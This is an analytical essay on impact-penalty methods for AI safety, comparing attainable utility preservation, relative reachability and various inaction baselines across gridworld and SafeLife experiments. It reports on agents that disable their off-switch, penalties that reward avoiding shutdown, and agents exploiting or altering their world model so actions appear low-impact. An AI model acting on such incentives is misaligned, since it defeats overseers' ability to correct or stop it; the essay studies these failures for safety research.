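The main experimental evidence for rollouts comes from the five gridworlds of Turner and colleagues. Options is the crate world, Correction is the off-switch test, Offset is the vase rescue, and Interference is the world with a pallet on its way to a worker. In Damage, a person paces back and forth across the agent's path. The hidden 2-point deduction applies to the side effect in all five worlds.

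Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world, and their rollouts also ended at step 9. The planning versions of AUP used the auxiliary values that model-free AUP had learned, so these agents used the same values in different ways.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP, with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
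| Model-free AUP, one step | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, initial inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalty on losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, initial inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

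Model-free AUP passed four of the five worlds without rollouts. Rollouts seem to matter only in Correction, where the delay is two steps.

Even in Correction, the design does not isolate the effect of rollouts. Full AUP uses rollouts and also plans with a perfect model, while model-free AUP does neither. No agent in the experiment planned with a perfect model and the stepwise baseline but compared only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues' explanation is still convincing, because a better model would not help an agent whose penalty for disabling the switch is close to zero. The penalty would be just as small if the agent computed it perfectly. Rollouts also aren't enough by themselves. The agents in the third and fifth rows simulated inaction too, but they failed because one compared the result with the wrong state and the other ignored gains.

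With rollouts, the result still depends on the penalty weight $\lambda$. As a rough estimate, if we leave out discounting and the small penalties for ordinary moves, disabling the switch and ending the episode at the goal each incur a scaled penalty of about 1. With the default $\lambda$ of 0.67, the agent would gain 1 for reaching the goal and lose 1.34 in penalties, so it does better to accept shutdown. If $\lambda$ were below about 0.5, it would again do better to disable the switch. A one-step comparison needs a $\lambda$ above 1 to prevent this, and at that weight the agent no longer finishes any task. Rollouts are an improvement because they leave a range of weights at which the agent is both useful and correctable.

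Turner and colleagues add that the results were not sensitive to the rollout length, provided it allowed for "relevant interaction with the environment". In Correction, a rollout is long enough once it gets past the moment of shutdown, and further steps change nothing because the agent stays off. The researchers had built the environment, so they knew when shutdown would happen. A designer who doesn't know how long an action takes to cause damage can't tell from this result whether nine steps are enough.

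### The tests of the discounted sum

Krakovna and colleagues tested the summed version in the sushi, vase and box worlds. Their agent learned by trial and error for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000. The researchers scored the last 100 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. A perfect model of the environment supplied the outcomes of doing nothing, so the agent did not have to learn them.

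With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure achieved nearly the best possible score in all three worlds. The unreachability measure failed only in the box world, for reasons unrelated to delay.

The paper introduces a method for catching delayed effects, but these results are limited evidence of how well it does so. The sushi and vase worlds test whether a penalty creates a bad incentive that was not there before. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, and the stepwise penalty with rollouts created neither interference nor offsetting in either. In none of the three worlds does the agent gain anything by setting off a loss that arrives later. In the vase world it could do so by putting the rescued vase back on the belt, but with the stepwise baseline it has no reason to. A stepwise penalty without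 rollouts would probably have passed too, as model-free AUP did in the similar worlds of Offset and Interference.

The off-switch world would have been a better test, and Krakovna and colleagues did run it with the other two baselines. They did not run it with the stepwise baseline, because their recursive implementation assumed that each state has exactly one successor when the agent does nothing, and that assumption does not hold there. They refer readers to Turner's results instead. The obstacle seems to lie in the implementation and not in the idea. Where chance plays a part, the rollout value of the next state can be replaced by its average over the possible next states:

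$$RV(s)=(1-\gamma)V(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[RV(s')\big]$$

This is the same kind of equation that reinforcement learning solves for ordinary values. The expected rollout value would be harder to estimate when the agent has to learn the probabilities, but the definition still applies.

The gridworlds include only one test in which an agent profits from an action with delayed consequences, and the delay is two steps. They support the claim that a rollout works when it is longer than the delay, which already followed from the arithmetic. They don't show how a penalty behaves when the delay is hundreds of steps, or when the simulation model's errors grow over the course of the rollout.

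### SafeLife and damage that spreads

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a more demanding environment in the same year as the AUP experiments. Its levels are built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells that all change together at every step. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain patterns and then leaves through an exit. Green patterns around the level don't affect the reward, but if the agent removes a single cell from one of them, the damage can spread for many steps.

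Wainwright and Eckersley let the board run for another 1,000 steps after the agent leaves, because it may still be changing. Over those steps, they record how often each square holds a living cell. They do the same with an untouched copy of the level that has run for equally long. The side effect score is the earth mover's distance between the two records, which measures how much cells would have to be shifted to turn one record into the other. A pattern that has moved slightly adds little to the score, while a missing or extra cell can add at most 1.

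This is an inaction rollout used for grading. Unlike the AUP penalty, it uses a world where the agent never acted as its baseline, and it measures the positions of cells rather than the agent's options. Averaging over 1,000 states also reduces the effect of randomness. Some levels contain spawners that produce new cells at random, so even two runs without an agent end in different states. With 1,000 samples, this difference is roughly 10% of the average number of random cells, and it shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which used SafeLife to train a separate safety agent, explains that the average is taken over later steps because effects in a changing environment can grow long after the episode has ended.

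In one kind of level, the agent has to reach the exit by walking through either a fragile pattern of oscillating green cells or a region of yellow cells in constant random motion. The two disturbances look similar at first, but the yellow region soon fills in again and leaves no trace of the agent, while the green pattern does not recover. The two routes would therefore seem about equally bad in a comparison made right after the disturbance, whereas one made much later would show only the damage to the green pattern.

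Wainwright and Eckersley intended the score only for testing, to find out whether an agent avoids damage that nobody has described to it. An agent trained on the score would learn to protect whatever the test measures. They also considered full simulations of the environment unsuitable for training, though they thought an agent might learn its own approximate model and use that for simulations.

When Turner and colleagues applied AUP to SafeLife in 2020, they went back to a one-step penalty instead of using rollouts, even though they were moving to a setting with more delayed damage. Their own comparison lists "immediate side effects" for the earlier gridworlds and chaos that "unfolds over time" for SafeLife. A neural network learned the Q-values for one auxiliary function, and the penalty was the difference between its estimates for the chosen action and the no-op in the current state.

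It worked better than the belt example would suggest. The researchers compared AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|
| Creating patterns, few green cells | 28% |
| Creating patterns, more green cells | 63% |
| Creating patterns, with random spawners | 39% |
| Removing patterns | about 75% |

In the level with spawners, AUP also collected 111% of the other agent's reward. These figures come from the levels the agents trained on, and results varied between randomly generated sets of levels.

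Two explanations seem plausible for AUP's success without rollouts. Much of the damage in SafeLife may be like the vase falling from the balcony, in that the agent can't stop a pattern from collapsing once it starts, so an accurate value estimate falls at once. The agent may also never have discovered how to repair a broken pattern in the million steps it had to learn its auxiliary task, in which case its value estimates would not assume that it could repair the damage later. A more skilled agent would lose that accidental protection. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, because the score combines early and late damage and does not show which part AUP reduced.

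The discount factor in these experiments was 0.97, much lower than in the gridworlds. At that rate, a reward loses half its weight in about 23 steps and more than 95% in 100 steps. In the level with more green cells, AUP's episodes grew to about 780 steps on average. Even a perfectly accurate penalty would have given almost no weight to damage that took a few hundred steps to appear.

### Longer waits and later work

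Turner thought much longer waits would be useful. In 2020 he considered an auxiliary function that equals 1 while the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. He noted that if designers plan to shut the agent down in five minutes, a one-step comparison gives it almost no penalty for preventing the shutdown. He then compared attainable utility after acting and waiting a week with that after only waiting a week. He wrote that this seemed to penalize all the classic catastrophe scenarios involving artificial general intelligence, because in each of them the AI gains power over its surroundings. This was a thought experiment, and he had no experimental results. He also expected that a clever enough agent could get around the formula, for instance by becoming far better at its own goal while keeping its measured ability to stay switched on the same.

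Some more recent work that builds on AUP has kept the one-step comparison. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) penalize an action for lowering any of several Q-values below that of the no-op, without simulating what follows. Their gridworld doesn't require simulation, since its side effect, smashing a vat, happens at once. But if side effects were delayed, their way of learning the Q-values would make the penalty more likely to miss them. Each update keeps the higher of the old and new estimates, so a value can never fall. If a rescue succeeded nine times in ten, the estimate would settle on the successful case, and the penalty of 24.5 that plain AUP gives for that vase would fall to 0.

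*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts AUP to an agent that can't observe the full state of the world and holds beliefs about it instead. The penalty is the average change in a set of auxiliary scores between the agent's current belief and its belief one step later. Nayebi defines inaction as leaving the state unchanged, so the method uses no rollout and no comparison with a world that goes on changing without the agent. If the auxiliary scores concern only whether the vase is whole, putting it on a moving belt would incur no penalty. The penalty would come at the step when the vase breaks, regardless of what the agent was doing then or who had put the vase there. An agent planning far enough ahead would consider that later penalty before using the belt, but it would have the same reason to stop the sushi from reaching the customer.

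*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, which may be smaller models or simple checks. It uses these scores to compare each candidate action with a cautious baseline action in the current state. A delayed effect therefore counts only to the extent that an overseer's score already reflects it.

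## What do inaction rollouts cost?

Inaction rollouts take extra computation and need a model of the world. They also penalize some actions that would be harmless if the agent finished what it started.

### Simulator steps and value look-ups

Suppose an agent chooses among $A$ actions, uses $n$ auxiliary reward functions and simulates $k$ steps. Each action needs its own rollout, which consists of the action followed by $k-1$ no-ops. The rollout that begins with the no-op serves as the baseline for the others. At the end of each rollout, the agent looks up its attainable utility for every auxiliary function. One decision therefore takes $Ak$ simulator steps and $An$ look-ups.

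The agents that Turner and colleagues tested in gridworlds had five actions and 30 auxiliary functions. A nine-step rollout for each action takes 45 simulator steps and 150 look-ups per decision. The plain formula needs the same 150 look-ups but no simulator. The discounted sum needs look-ups at every step, which makes 1,350 for its first nine terms unless the agent computes it recursively.

The simulations add almost no computation for the planning agents in those gridworlds. An agent that searches through all of the roughly 1.95 million sequences of nine actions has already simulated "move left, then wait eight times". Such a search is feasible only in very small worlds. In larger ones, a learning agent has to run the rollouts in addition to its training. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues trained the agent for five million steps, 3.9 million of them on the AUP reward. Running two 100-step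 rollouts at each of those 3.9 million steps, one for the chosen action and one for the no-op, would have added 780 million simulator steps. The computation grows linearly with $k$, but in the worst case the $k$ needed to reach the damage is exponential in the number of variables that describe the world.

If an action can have several outcomes, the agent has to average over $m$ sampled rollouts per action, which multiplies both counts by $m$, to $Akm$ steps and $Anm$ look-ups. Using too few samples also biases the penalty upward. Suppose a passer-by takes a vase off its belt half the time, whatever the agent does, so that each rollout ends with a value of 250 or 0. An average over 100 rollouts has a standard error of 12.5, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 18. AUP takes the absolute value of this difference, so positive and negative errors don't cancel.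 An action with no effect on the vase therefore gets a penalty of about 14 on average, and reducing that to 1.4 takes 10,000 rollouts per action. If the designer can control the simulator's randomness, using the same random events in both simulations removes much of the noise.

In a chaotic world, the two simulations diverge even when nothing is random. Lindner and colleagues point out that almost any action then leads to a very different state from the no-op, so the agent incurs large penalties for everything and does best by doing nothing. If the designer lowers $\lambda$ so that the agent acts, the smaller penalty may allow real damage as well as harmless changes. Lindner and colleagues take up a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who wrote an early paper on low-impact AI, to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of two individual histories. Estimating those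 probabilities would again take many rollouts per action.

Relative reachability takes even more computation because it needs a value for every pair of states. A gridworld with 50 states has 2,500 pairs, while SafeLife, with billions of states, has more than $10^{18}$. Discovering one new move can change many of these values, since every state that leads to the start of the move may now have a shorter path to every state reachable after it. Krakovna and colleagues call the exact measure intractable beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states. AUP needs values for only a few functions.

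### A model of doing nothing

A rollout also needs a model that predicts what happens when the agent does nothing. A model-free agent learns the Q-values that the one-step formula compares, but not what state the world would be in after nine no-ops.

In principle, such an agent could use the recursive formula to learn rollout values from experience, but it would have to repeatedly take no action and observe what happens. To learn that a vase on the belt ends up broken, it would have to put vases on the belt and let them fall, which is the damage the penalty is meant to prevent. Krakovna and colleagues left a model-free way of computing the baseline to future work.

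The alternative is to learn a world model. Most such models predict one step at a time and use each prediction as the input for the next. Suppose each step adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$. After $H$ steps, the error is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})=\epsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

for $L$ other than 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the growth rate as roughly $\epsilon L^H/(L-1)$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the limits are:

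| Error multiplier $L$ | After 9 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 1,378 |

These are worst cases, and real errors stop growing once a prediction is as wrong as it can be. Still, three models that look about equally good after nine steps can have very different errors after 100. The effect on the penalty depends on the type of rollout. If a vase breaks at step 9 and the model predicts that it breaks at step 10, a single comparison at step 9 gives 0 instead of 250, while the discounted sum gives 241 instead of 242.

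In *SkyJEPA*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how these errors build up in models of a four-rotor drone. After the first step, the model predicts from a state slightly off the drone's true path, and the gap tends to widen as the rollout continues. Their own model predicts a compact summary of the state instead of the state itself. They report more accurate long-range predictions, but the model still predicts each summary from the previous one.

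Learned models' predictions still get worse over the rollout lengths that a penalty might need. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replayed 100-step stretches of robot tasks through three world models. The models were about equally accurate at first, but by step 100 the weakest one's predictions were severely corrupted in all three examples. A training method designed to limit compounding errors gave the best results. Longer imagined rollouts also produced better robot policies within the range tested, so an imperfect model can still be useful for training.

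An impact penalty depends on the difference between two rollouts that differ in one action, so errors common to both partly cancel. But if the model's predictions barely depend on the action, both rollouts show the same future and the penalty is zero. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in text-based environments. Their model predicts all the changes along a sequence of actions in one pass, without feeding predicted states back in. At ten steps, it beat the strongest comparison model by 12.3% in one environment and 9.3% in another, and in a third the error fell by nearly 30%. When the researchers varied the future actions, only their model's predictions changed with them to a statistically significant degree. The other models' predictions showed no significant change or changed in the wrong direction. With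 one of those models, the predicted future could be the same whether the agent puts the vase on the belt or leaves it on the table.

The type of error matters too. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) argues that the term "compounding error" hides what deteriorates in a long rollout. The paper distinguishes kinematics, which describes motion only by position, velocity and acceleration, from dynamics, which also involves mass, friction and contact. As the title suggests, imagined rollouts capture only the first. A model with this limitation might predict the vase's path along the belt quite well but get its impact with the floor wrong.

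*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists conservative rollout horizons and uncertainty estimates among the remedies. Shorter rollouts are a poor remedy because they miss the delayed effects that the rollouts were supposed to catch. Uncertainty estimates seem more promising. An agent could treat an uncertain forecast as a possible loss, although it would then be penalized for a growing number of harmless actions as rollouts get longer.

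Optimization makes the model's errors worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the term model exploitation for an agent's tendency to take advantage of flaws in the model it plans with. An agent that maximizes reward minus penalty will favour actions whose delayed damage the model fails to predict. *Low impact agency* says the agent would also have a reason to change its own model so that its actions appear to have little impact.

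### Actions that need a follow-up

Even with a perfect model, a rollout can give the wrong penalty, because it simulates the agent doing nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump. In the simulation, the agent takes off but can't prepare to land, so it may incur a penalty for a fall that would never happen.

Suppose a robot lights a stove at step 0 and turns it off at step 10, when the food is ready. If the stove stayed on, the kitchen would catch fire at step 30. The only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the kitchen is undamaged, so an intact kitchen is worth 250. With a 40-step rollout, lighting the stove incurs a penalty of 250, even if the robot has always turned it off before. Turning it off incurs another 250, because doing nothing would lead to a fire and AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. With a 15-step rollout,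 both penalties are 0. Lengthening the rollout to catch more delayed damage therefore also penalizes more actions that the agent would have completed safely.

This affected the agent's behavior in Beware of Dog, a gridworld in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. The simulated wait lasts until the end of the plan, so stepping into the dog's path early incurs a penalty for the collision that would follow if the agent stayed there. The agent held back until near the end of its plan, when the remaining wait was too short for a collision, and then crossed.

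Turner's point about switching the agent off partway through a plan applies here. If someone switches a robot off at step 5, the stove stays on, so the penalty for lighting it reflects a real risk. But the agent's timing in Beware of Dog weakens this argument. If someone had switched the agent off while it stood in the dog's path, the collision would presumably still have happened, but after the simulated wait ended.

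In tasks that need continuous control, doing nothing is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues note that a car on a highway will probably crash if the agent stops driving. Krakovna and colleagues describe a winding road, where a no-op at any point leads to a crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car incurs no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A longer rollout makes this worse, since a crash in both simulations removes most other differences between them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but acknowledge that it is hard to define one that doesn't depend on the task.

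### Simulating the agent's own policy

Lindner and colleagues propose simulating what the agent would do next. After the action under consideration, the rollout would follow the agent's current policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state. The baseline would still assume inaction. In this simulation, the jumping agent prepares its landing and the robot turns off the stove.

Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, suggests comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with a rollout of inaction only once, at the start of the episode. In her example, a car speeds up toward its destination, with a red light and a pedestrian on the way. As soon as the agent accelerates, an inaction rollout produces a penalty for hitting the pedestrian, even if the agent would have stopped at the light. A rollout of the agent's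 policy produces no such penalty if the agent would stop.

The table uses the stove example to show how much the details matter. It compares the careful robot with a careless one that lights the stove and never turns it off. All comparisons use a 40-step horizon, and the figures are total unscaled penalties.

| What the simulations assume | Careful robot | Careless robot |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction in both, compared at every step | 500 | 250 |
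| Policy after the action, inaction in the baseline, compared at every step | 2,500 | 250 |
| Policy in both, compared at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Policy in one, inaction in the other, compared once at the start | 0 | 250 |

With inaction in both simulations, the careless robot has the lower total because leaving a lit stove on incurs no penalty. The second row combines the proposal by Lindner and colleagues with AUP and the stepwise baseline. Lighting the stove no longer incurs a penalty if the robot is going to turn it off. But at each of steps 1 to 10, the robot's own future contains an intact kitchen and the baseline contains a fire, so the robot incurs a penalty of 250, even on steps when it does nothing. Penalizing only losses would give the correct totals, 0 for the careful robot and 250 for the careless one, but the losses-only version of AUP disabled its off-switch.

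Using the policy in both simulations restores the zero penalty for doing nothing, but it also leaves the fire unpenalized. If the careless robot waits for one step, its policy lights the stove on the next, so the kitchen burns in both simulations. The agent therefore receives no penalty for any harm that it would cause a moment later anyway.

Only the single comparison at the start gives the right result for both robots. *Low impact agency* discusses a similar scheme, in which the agent commits to a policy for a fixed number of steps, and points out that this is equivalent to using the initial inaction baseline for that period. The scheme therefore allows offsetting within the period and misses damage after it. A little offsetting may be good, since a robot that goes out for groceries should close the door behind it. Reversing changes from long ago is riskier because people may now rely on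 them.

Any penalty of this kind depends on a policy that the agent is still learning. With the standard formula, the penalty for an action in a given state stabilizes once the agent has learned the auxiliary values, and Turner and colleagues prove that Q-learning then converges. Their proof does not cover a penalty that changes whenever the policy does. Suppose a half-trained robot turns the stove off with probability $q$. The expected penalty for lighting it is $250(1-q)$, or $1-q$ after scaling. If a meal is worth 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.67, cooking is worthwhile only when $q$ is above about 0.25. A robot that starts below this level may learn to avoid the stove, stop practicing turning it off, and never discover that it could cook safely.

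A commenter on Krakovna's post doubted that a penalty based on the complete policy would make standard learning methods easier to apply. She replied that the agent could sample by running its policy and inaction for a random number of steps and comparing the resulting states. She acknowledged that this requires a complete model of the environment, while an inaction rollout needs only the outcome of the no-op in each state. The agent also needs a policy that it can run quickly. An agent that plans from scratch at every step would have to work out its later plans, and the penalties for them, inside each rollout.

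Simulating the policy also gives up the protection against interruptions that Turner valued. The careful robot incurs no penalty for lighting the stove because, in the simulation, the robot is still running at step 10. The penalty therefore leaves out the risk that the kitchen will burn down if someone switches the robot off at step 5.

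## Which delayed effects do long rollouts still miss?

A long enough inaction rollout detects a delayed loss at the step when the agent sets it in motion. With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the whole penalty at that step and cannot lower it afterwards, so it has no reason to prevent the damage, even if doing so would take only one more step.

Suppose an action at step 0 starts a process that will destroy something worth $L$ unless the agent later intervenes. If the rollout is long enough to include the loss, the penalty at step 0 is $L$. From step 1 on, doing nothing also leads to the loss, so the loss is part of the baseline.

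| What the agent does later | Penalty at step 0 | Later penalty, losses only | Later penalty, all differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the loss happen | $L$ | 0 | 0 |
| Prevents it | $L$ | 0 | $L$ |

Prevention never brings the total below $L$. Under AUP, which also penalizes gains, prevention doubles the total, which is why the careless robot with the lit stove scored better. A longer rollout changes none of these entries, because the loss already falls within the simulated period. The discounted sum, whose rollout never ends, gives the same pattern.

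### The open door

In the future-task paper, Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to go to the store. It must open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

They describe the states without numbers, so this example assumes that every move takes one step and that the wind breaks the vase one step after the agent goes out, unless the agent uses that step to close the door. The only auxiliary function again gives a reward of 1 for each step the vase is whole, so an intact vase is worth 250. Reaching the store ends the episode, but the vase keeps its value because somebody may want it later. The penalties below hold for any rollout of two steps or more.

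| Where the agent is | What it does | Vase's value after the action and a wait | Vase's value after only waiting | Penalty, losses only | Penalty, all differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, door closed | Opens the door and steps out | 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Outside, door open | Walks to the store | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside, door open | Closes the door | 250 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Outside, door closed | Walks to the store | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0 |

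Opening the door costs 250 whether or not the agent closes it afterwards. To see what the agent would choose, let the store be worth 2, divide each penalty by 250, and set $\lambda$ to 0.67. With $\gamma$ at 0.996, the discounted totals are:

| Route | Stepwise, losses only | Stepwise, all differences | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open | 1.322 | 1.322 | 1.325 |
| Close the door | 1.314 | 0.647 | 1.984 |
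| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With either stepwise penalty, the agent leaves the door open and the vase breaks. When the penalty counts only losses, leaving the door open scores 0.008 higher than closing it, because closing it delays reaching the store by one step. No choice of $\lambda$ can reverse that order, because the rollout gives both routes the same penalty. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.99, the agent stays at home instead of going out and closing the door.

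The initial inaction baseline compares the agent's state with one in which the door was never opened. A broken vase counts as a loss in that comparison, so the agent closes the door.

### The red light and the winding road

The red-light example from the post Krakovna wrote as Vika works the same way. When the agent accelerates, the inaction rollout counts the later collision with the pedestrian. The car then keeps moving unless the agent brakes, so at the light, doing nothing means driving through. Hitting the pedestrian at that point adds no penalty, while braking probably does.

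Armstrong commented that the example showed a need for more "semantic structure", or information about what events mean to people, such as that a pedestrian's death is bad but a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the agent has no reason to undo either effect. She added that large effects are distinguished from small ones by the measure that compares two states, and that both AUP and relative reachability would assign a greater loss of options to the death. The arithmetic supports her, since a larger $L$ raises the penalty for accelerating but gives the agent no reason to brake.

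Another commenter, adamShimi, suggested comparing both braking and driving on with the current state, in which the pedestrian is alive. Turner liked the idea but said it creates a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. An agent that is running now and could prevent its own shutdown would incur a large penalty for letting someone switch it off.

The stepwise baseline also fails on the winding road, where a no-op means a crash. The agent prevents this crash at every step as part of its job, whereas the open door and the moving car are effects of its own earlier action. *Low impact agency* extends the point to any task that is harmful to stop suddenly. The initial inaction baseline helps if the car was parked when the episode began. But Lindner and colleagues point out that this baseline also contains a crash if the agent takes over from a human driver on the highway.

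Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, though they concede that designing one takes expert knowledge and isn't always feasible. In the future-task paper, the baseline represents whatever happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent isn't held responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. Both approaches have drawbacks. If the default includes a crash, the agent isn't penalized for crashing. But if a "safe" baseline policy rescued vases, the agent would be penalized for every vase it failed to rescue. As a compromise, Turner suggested training a deliberately simple policy to represent what should normally happen and using it in place of the no-op.

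### Good and bad offsetting

The stepwise baseline became popular because it stops offsetting, such as putting the rescued vase back on its belt. But closing the door is offsetting too, since both actions bring the world closer to what it would have been without the agent. The stepwise baseline resets after every action, which removes the agent's reason to do either.

Krakovna's post describes a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding bad offsetting. In her view, whether offsetting is good depends on whether the effect is part of the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the store, so it should undo the effects of opening it. In the other task, the goal is to save the vase, so the agent should leave the effects of saving it in place. The starting-state baseline avoids the trade-off, but it gives the agent a reason to take the customer's sushi.

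Krakovna said on AXRP (2021) that she no longer thought the stepwise baseline was simply better. The host, Daniel Filan, raised cases where it is harder to tell which consequences an agent should undo. An agent that builds a nuclear power plant should clean up the pollution, but an agent that finds a cure for cancer shouldn't undo the longer lives that follow. Neither consequence is part of the reward for building the plant or finding the cure. Krakovna agreed that separating wanted from unwanted consequences might take information about human preferences.

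Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others, to decide which effects the agent may offset. The agent would have to leave alone whatever follows from reaching the goal, and could offset everything else. This works for the vase and the door. It seems to fail for the power plant, because the pollution also follows from completing the plant, so the agent would have to leave it alone along with the electricity. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a distinct goal state.

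### Rewarding the finished state

Krakovna prefers to return to the initial inaction baseline and let the task reward prevent bad offsetting. The designer rewards every state in which the task remains done, instead of rewarding its completion once. Suppose that keeping the vase off the belt incurs a penalty of 3 per step. If the agent gets a single reward of 50 for rescuing the vase, keeping it safe afterwards only adds penalties. If the agent instead gets 5 for every step on which the vase is intact, it gains a net 2 per step and leaves the vase where it is. If the penalty were 6 per step, the agent would never take the vase off the belt. With either penalty, the per-step reward gives the agent no reason to collect a reward and then undo the work.

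The single reward in the original vase world described the task poorly. In Krakovna's first version, the agent kept putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again to collect more reward. She stopped this by arranging the belt so that the agent couldn't catch up with a vase it had put back, which she called "a bit of a hack" on AXRP.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this solution. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough for the agent to accept side effects in the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state because they give reward throughout. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the work is done has a reason to avoid shutdown.

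Earlier experiments strengthen the last objection. When Krakovna and colleagues ran the off-switch test with the initial inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses, but not if it counted all differences. The future-task reward also ignores gains, so it would presumably fail this test even without a continuing reward.

The initial baseline also misses effects that occur after the episode ends. If the wind rises ten steps after the agent reaches the store, the vase is still whole when the comparison stops. The future-task reward wouldn't count the loss either if an agent pursuing the later task could get back in time to close the door, because the reward would be calculated as if the agent did so. Attainable utility had the same problem with the vase on the belt.

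### Resetting the baseline, or comparing only once

If the designer can't reward the finished state, Krakovna suggested restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. In the vase world, the new baseline starts with the vase safe. On the trip to the store, the agent earns nothing until it arrives, so the old baseline, in which the door stays closed, still applies when it steps outside. She stressed that the new baseline only starts from the rewarded state and keeps changing as if the agent did nothing. Holding that state fixed would bring back interference.

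The method assumes that task rewards are rare, but designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning. A reward of 0.1 for leaving the house would restart the baseline with the door open, so the agent would have no reason to close it. If every step earned a reward, the method would amount to the stepwise baseline.

Restarting can also hide a pending effect, so Krakovna would add inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. These rollouts penalize the agent for pending effects, but the original problem returns for any effect it could fix only later. An agent rewarded for completing the power plant would be penalized at that moment for the predicted pollution, and would gain nothing by cleaning it up. Krakovna called restarting after each completed subtask ad hoc, and said she had no good answer on which baseline to use.

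A single comparison at the start, between the agent's whole policy and inaction, handles the door as well as it handled the stove, though it still needs a complete model of the environment. The designer can instead repeat the comparison for one fixed period after another, as in the scheme from *Low impact agency*. But if one period ends just after the agent opens the door, the next begins with the door open, and closing it no longer counts in the agent's favour.

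### Why the initial baseline needs a clock

The initial inaction baseline has to use the same time step as the agent's current state. After the agent has acted for 50 steps, the penalty compares the current state with the world after 50 steps of inaction. Identical states reached at different times can therefore have different penalties.

Suppose the agent knocks the sushi to the floor at step 1, and the customer would otherwise have eaten it at step 5. The penalty includes the loss of the dish at step 3, when the baseline still has it on the belt, but not at step 7, when it is gone from the baseline too. The room the agent sees may be the same at both steps, so the current state and action can be insufficient to predict the reward. This violates the Markov property, which standard learning methods assume and which requires the current state and action to be enough to predict the next state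 and reward. Adding a step counter to the state restores this property, but in a 20-step episode it can multiply the number of states by 20.

Krakovna also suggests sampling one state at random from the inaction rollout and using it as the baseline throughout. If the episode lasts 20 steps and the customer eats at step 5, about a quarter of the sampled states would contain uneaten sushi, which brings back part of the incentive to take the dish.

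For an agent that works for years, the comparison with a world in which it never acted becomes doubtful. Krakovna noted on AXRP that this hypothetical world grows less like the actual one over time, and so less relevant to what the agent should do next.

Random events also make the comparison harder. The proof that the future-task reward avoids interference covers only deterministic environments. Suppose a visitor breaks a vase in 10% of episodes. In a baseline averaged over all episodes, the vase has a 90% chance of being intact, so when the visitor breaks it, the agent receives 90% of the full penalty. Krakovna and colleagues would compare the agent with a baseline in which the same random events occur. A simulator can do this by reusing its random seed, the number that determines those events, but they see no clear way to do it in the real world.

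### Agents that restrict themselves

In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020), Armstrong objects that the stepwise, initial inaction and starting-state baselines can all make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. Other parties could exploit such an agent by charging it for restrictions that bring it no real benefit.

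In his example, a robot earns a reward at a blue button eight steps away. The only auxiliary function pays $p$ for reaching a red button. The red button is seven steps away at the start, three steps away at the nearest point on the route, and seven again at the end. AUP penalizes both the rise and the fall in attainable utility, for a total of

$$2p(\gamma^3-\gamma^7)$$

Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south, toward the red button, for $n$ turns, without using up a turn. To reach the button, it would have to wait until the block ended and then take three steps south. Its attainable utility drops once, from $p\gamma^7$ to $p\gamma^{n+3}$, and the walk adds no further penalty because the robot's position no longer affects how soon it could get there. The total penalty is $p(\gamma^7-\gamma^{n+3})$.

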